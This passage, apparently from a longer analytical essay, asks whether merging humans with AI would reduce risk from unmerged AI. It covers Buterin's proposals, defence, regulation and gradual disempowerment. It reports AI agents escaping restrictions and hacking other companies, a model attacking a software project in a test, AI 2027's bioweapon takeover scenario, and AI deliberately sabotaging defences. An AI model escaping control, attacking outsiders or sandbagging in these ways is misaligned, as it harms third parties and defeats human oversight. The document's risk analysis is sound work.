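This is a good argument for keeping people in charge, but a weaker one for merging them with AI. The council can set goals and reject plans without a brain implant. It also needs enough time to consider each decision. An official who approves 1,000 AI recommendations in a working day has about 30 seconds for each, which is seldom enough to judge whether it should be approved. A law could give officials more time by making everyone wait for a proper human decision, but it would protect slower merged systems only if it also applied to AI systems with no human part.

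## What merging leaves undone about AI systems with no human part

Even if the first merged people are trustworthy and their AI components share their goals, a company in another country could build an unmerged AI, one with no human part, and give it dangerous goals by mistake. The merged people's good intentions would not change those goals.

### The least careful developer

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined an island where each landowner builds one stretch of the sea wall. In a storm, the water comes in at the lowest stretch, so one careless owner can flood everybody. Hirshleifer contrasted this with shooting down a missile, where a single good shot protects the whole population.

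If one dangerous AI system can do worldwide damage, a single careless developer can keep the risk high even when all the others are safe. Suppose nine careful developers each have a 1% chance per year of releasing such a system, and a tenth, careless developer has a 20% chance. If these chances are independent, the total risk is about 27% a year. If the nine careful developers switched entirely to perfectly safe merged systems, the total risk would still be 20%. The careful developers would probably be the most willing to switch, but their switching reduces the risk least.

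Wood (2024), in *Notes from BGI24*, describes about a dozen people at an AI conference whose proposals repeatedly ran into the same problem, that a rival developer could gain speed by leaving out the proposed check. One proposal was that an AI should ask people whenever it was unsure what they would approve of. Another was to keep it in an isolated environment and check its recommendations before anyone acted on them. Sotala and Yampolskiy report a related argument from the economist James Miller that the more developers there are, the more risks each will take, because each expects somebody else to take them first.

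Merging could reduce this risk if it removed the reason for building unmerged AI. niplav suggests that sufficiently intelligent biological humans might make artificial superintelligence unnecessary. But they would have to do the same work about as quickly and cheaply as AI, and the human part slows a merged system down once AI surpasses people.

Merging would therefore protect everyone else only if merged people defended them against unmerged AI, rules stopped anyone from building such AI, or its makers aligned it.

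### Unmerged AI in late 2026

The leading AI systems of late 2026 are all unmerged. Many are agents that work through long tasks without a person directing each step.

The model that attacked a real software project during the UK AI Security Institute's test in July 2026 had no human part. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) also recounts that agents inside OpenAI broke out of their restrictions in May, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. It presents these events as a warning. Neither incident came close to a global catastrophe, but in both cases AI systems acted against outsiders who had no say in how the systems were built or tested.

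Some unmerged systems are also beyond their makers' control once released. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make it work, so anyone with suitable computers can run it, alter it or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander estimates that the best open-weight models are about six months behind the best closed ones. He argues that if the closed models were aligned, their makers would have six months to prepare for each new danger.

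### Buterin's case for merging

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, has thought more about unmerged AI than most people who favour merging. In *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), he first considers putting one global organisation in charge of superintelligent AI. He doubts that people would trust any organisation with so much power. In nine small Twitter polls, most respondents preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting a single group monopolise it.

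Buterin then considers having many competing AI systems, so that none could dominate. Ethereum has tried something similar with the programs that run its network. The most popular program's share fell from over 70% to under 45%, but only because people worked to reduce it. Buterin fears that the strongest AI could improve itself and pull ahead, and that people would then be too weak to restore the balance. Humans might live as the AI systems' pets even if the balance held.

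So he proposes merging in stages. It could begin with tools such as an image editor in which an artist and an AI take turns improving a picture. Brain interfaces would later cut the time a person and machine take to exchange information from seconds to milliseconds, and people might eventually upload their minds. He argues that human feedback at every step would reduce the incentive to leave high-level planning to the AI, making the AI less likely to act against human values. Because brain interfaces could read from and write to people's minds, he wants an open-source movement that takes security seriously to lead the work.

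This argument improves on Musk's by explaining how the person would stay involved. But it also depends on Buterin's view that, without a world government able to stop every small group, somebody will eventually build a superintelligent AI. If he is right, somebody will probably also build one without a human part, and the merged people will have to coexist with it.

His later essays focus on that problem. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) recommends slowing down the most advanced AI, spreading its benefits and strengthening the world's defences. His policy proposals there do not include merging. By December 2026 he was calling for public access to models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026).

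### Could merged people defend everyone else?

With a strong enough defence, a few capable defenders could protect everyone from the least careful developer, so the problem would resemble Hirshleifer's missile shield rather than his sea wall. Whether this is possible depends partly on whether attack or defence is easier.

Buterin's 2025 essay makes a detailed case for defence in response to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one version of the scenario, an AI infects almost everyone with quietly spreading biological weapons in 2030 and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve.

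He suggests that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold, that telling people at once when they are infected could cut it threefold, and that stronger immune defences could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce it by a factor of

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

In a population without immunity, a person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold reduction would cut this to one or fewer, so an outbreak would stop growing. The three factors are rough guesses, and they multiply only if the measures work independently. An AI could also design a more contagious disease. But Buterin points out that defenders don't need to win completely. If an attack had a high chance of partly failing, an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk it.

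He is also optimistic about computer security in the long run. An attacker who alone has a superintelligent bug-finder will find many flaws, but developers who have one too can fix them before releasing their software. He suggests countering persuasion by giving each person an AI that runs on their own device, is loyal to them and warns them about manipulation.

These defences do not depend on merging. An air filter protects people with or without implants, and a loyal AI can send its warnings to a phone. Merged people might invent such defences sooner, but an aligned AI working with ordinary scientists might do the same.

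In the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo replied that he would agree about the biological defences if an aligned superintelligence were competing with the misaligned ones, but asked what would happen without one. Another commenter warned that AI systems planning a takeover could fail to produce a crucial defence, or deliberately produce a poor one. More AI companies might not help, because they would train their systems with similar methods and data.

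Advocates of merging can answer Kokotajlo that if merging had worked, the merged people would be the ally he was asking for. They could check whether a vaccine designed by an unmerged AI was any good, and make a better one.

Merged defenders might still be too slow during an attack. If an unmerged AI thinks a thousand times faster than a person, it can do about a week's worth of thinking while a merged defender considers a decision for ten minutes. The defender could let the AI component respond alone, but that component would then need good goals of its own. Sotala and Yampolskiy similarly argue that neither humans nor narrow AI systems could police advanced AI for long, so policing it would require AI systems that reliably shared human values.

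Merged people would have more time if they stayed ahead, but how much a lead is worth depends on how AI improves. If ability doubles every year, a developer six months ahead is always about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin pointed out that a small lead widens if growth is faster than exponential. For instance, suppose ability grows in proportion to 1/(*T* − *t*), which rises without limit as the date *T* approaches. A developer *L* years ahead is then more capable by a factor of

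1 + *L*/(*T* − *t*)

With a six-month lead, this factor is 1.1 five years before *T* and 7 one month before it. Merged people's defences would become much stronger if they held the lead. But an unmerged AI would be more likely to hold it because it has no human part, and merged people might then have no chance of catching up.

Trying to secure the lead could itself be dangerous. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) criticises a plan that Alexander defends. Under this plan, safety-minded companies race ahead, use their lead to make powerful AI safer and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin thinks this is equivalent to an openly domineering race, since both rely on the good side reaching powerful AI first. According to EconoTimes, he also argues that if several laboratories followed the plan, each could see the others as a threat. A group that merged with AI first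 to protect everyone would be following a similar plan, and its rivals might respond by dropping their own safeguards.

### Could rules stop others from building it?

Few laws passed by late 2026 would stop a company from building a powerful AI with no human part. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. Illinois will also require yearly independent audits starting in 2028. These laws may expose careless developers, but they do not limit how long an AI may act without a person involved.

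The European Union's AI Act will require that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire, and stop them if necessary. But lawmakers have postponed this requirement until December 2027 at the earliest. Even then, the Act will allow a system to work on its own as long as someone can step in.

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would go much further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain traits that might lead to it. Even this bill would restrict AI systems based on what they can do, not whether they have a human part, so it might also ban the superintelligent AI component that Musk wants to connect to people's brains.

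Lawmakers could make an exception for merged systems, but they would have to decide how much the human part must do. Otherwise, a company could attach a person to an autonomous AI, have that person approve every decision without reading it, and call the result a merge.

Enforcement may be easiest at the chip factory. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander argues that governments already regulate drug factories without watching everyone else, and that chip factories are fewer and belong to bigger companies. Bitcoinist quotes Buterin as saying that if liability rules were not enough, he would favour a stronger measure requiring weekly signatures from several international bodies for the most powerful AI chips. In an emergency, these bodies could withhold their signatures to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two.

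Such controls would work less well if developers learned to build dangerous AI with fewer chips, or if more factories could make the chips, as Wood expects. They would also do less about open-weight models that people could already run on ordinary computers. Buterin fears that armed forces, which he considers the main source of risk, would demand an exemption from any hardware treaty.

Countries would also have to cooperate. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that one country's refusal could lead to catastrophe. If other countries held back, that country could expect an even greater economic and military advantage from going ahead. An AI project might also be easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme, although the largest projects need a lot of money and equipment. Carl Shulman, whose proposal they discuss, suggests that AI inspectors could examine a country's secrets and report only treaty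 violations. But each country would have to trust that the inspectors had no other goals.

If rules did stop unmerged superintelligence, they would weaken the case for merging. Musk and Altman want people to merge because they think nobody will prevent such AI. If governments could prevent it, people would have less to keep up with. Merging might still be useful if the rules could hold for only a few decades, but there would be much less reason to rush.

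### Aligning the unmerged systems

The remaining option is to give unmerged AI systems good goals, which is the original alignment problem. Researchers who had merged with AI might be better at solving it, but so might researchers made more intelligent in other ways.

If engineers learned how to align the AI component of a merged system, they could probably use much of the same method on an unmerged one. But the method would not transfer if the component learned its goals from one person's brain, because an unmerged AI would have no such brain to learn from. In that case, engineers would have made a few merged systems safe without learning how to align AI that has no human part.

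Even a reliable alignment method would protect people only if developers used it. If it made training 20% more expensive, careful companies might pay, but a careless one could spend the money on a more capable model. Publishing the method and making it cheap would help more than merging the careful companies' staff with their own AI.

### Losing control without a takeover

People could lose control even if no AI attacks them. Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that human influence could disappear because economies, governments and cultures gradually stop needing people. Companies now have to attract workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives ordinary people some power even where they have no vote. If AI systems filled most of these roles, institutions could ignore people's wishes with little consequence.

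Each loss of human influence could make the next more likely. A company that had replaced its workers with AI might use the profits to lobby against taxes on AI. A government that depended on the company's taxes might then respond less to voters. Every decision could seem sensible to the person making it, and no AI would need to plan the outcome.

Sotala and Yampolskiy recall that the number of working horses in Britain peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and had fallen below two million by 1924 as engines took over their work, even though the people who bought tractors had nothing against horses. There was always a wage at which people would have kept employing the horses, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

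Merging is meant to prevent this by making people more useful. Horses could not learn to operate the tractors that replaced them, but a merged person could keep contributing to companies and governments that no longer needed unaided people. This may be the best reason to merge, and it does not require anyone to win a war against AI.

But Buterin's human feedback at every step would survive only where competition allowed it. Suppose merged businesses begin with 99% of the economy and grow by 10% a year, while fully automated ones grow by 30%. After 30 years, the merged businesses are about 17 times as large as they were, but their share has fallen to about 40%, even though nobody has taken anything from them by force. These growth rates are invented, and laws or customers' preferences might keep the gap between them much smaller.

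People could perhaps accept a smaller share. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe the economist Robin Hanson's hope that AI systems will respect property rights if the law also serves their interests. People might then live on their wealth, as pensioners do, without having to compete. Sotala and Yampolskiy object that much more intelligent machines could talk people into one bad trade after another, leaving them with almost nothing without breaking any contract. Merged people would be harder to cheat, but anyone who had not merged would need their protection.

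Kulveit and colleagues also think it would not be enough to make each AI system do what its designers intend. A company's AI could faithfully increase profits, and a ministry's could faithfully cut costs, while both left people with less influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want societies to measure how much influence people still have, limit AI's influence where necessary and strengthen institutions that answer to people. A country that did this alone might grow more slowly than its neighbours, so it would face the same pressure as a merged business competing with an automated one.
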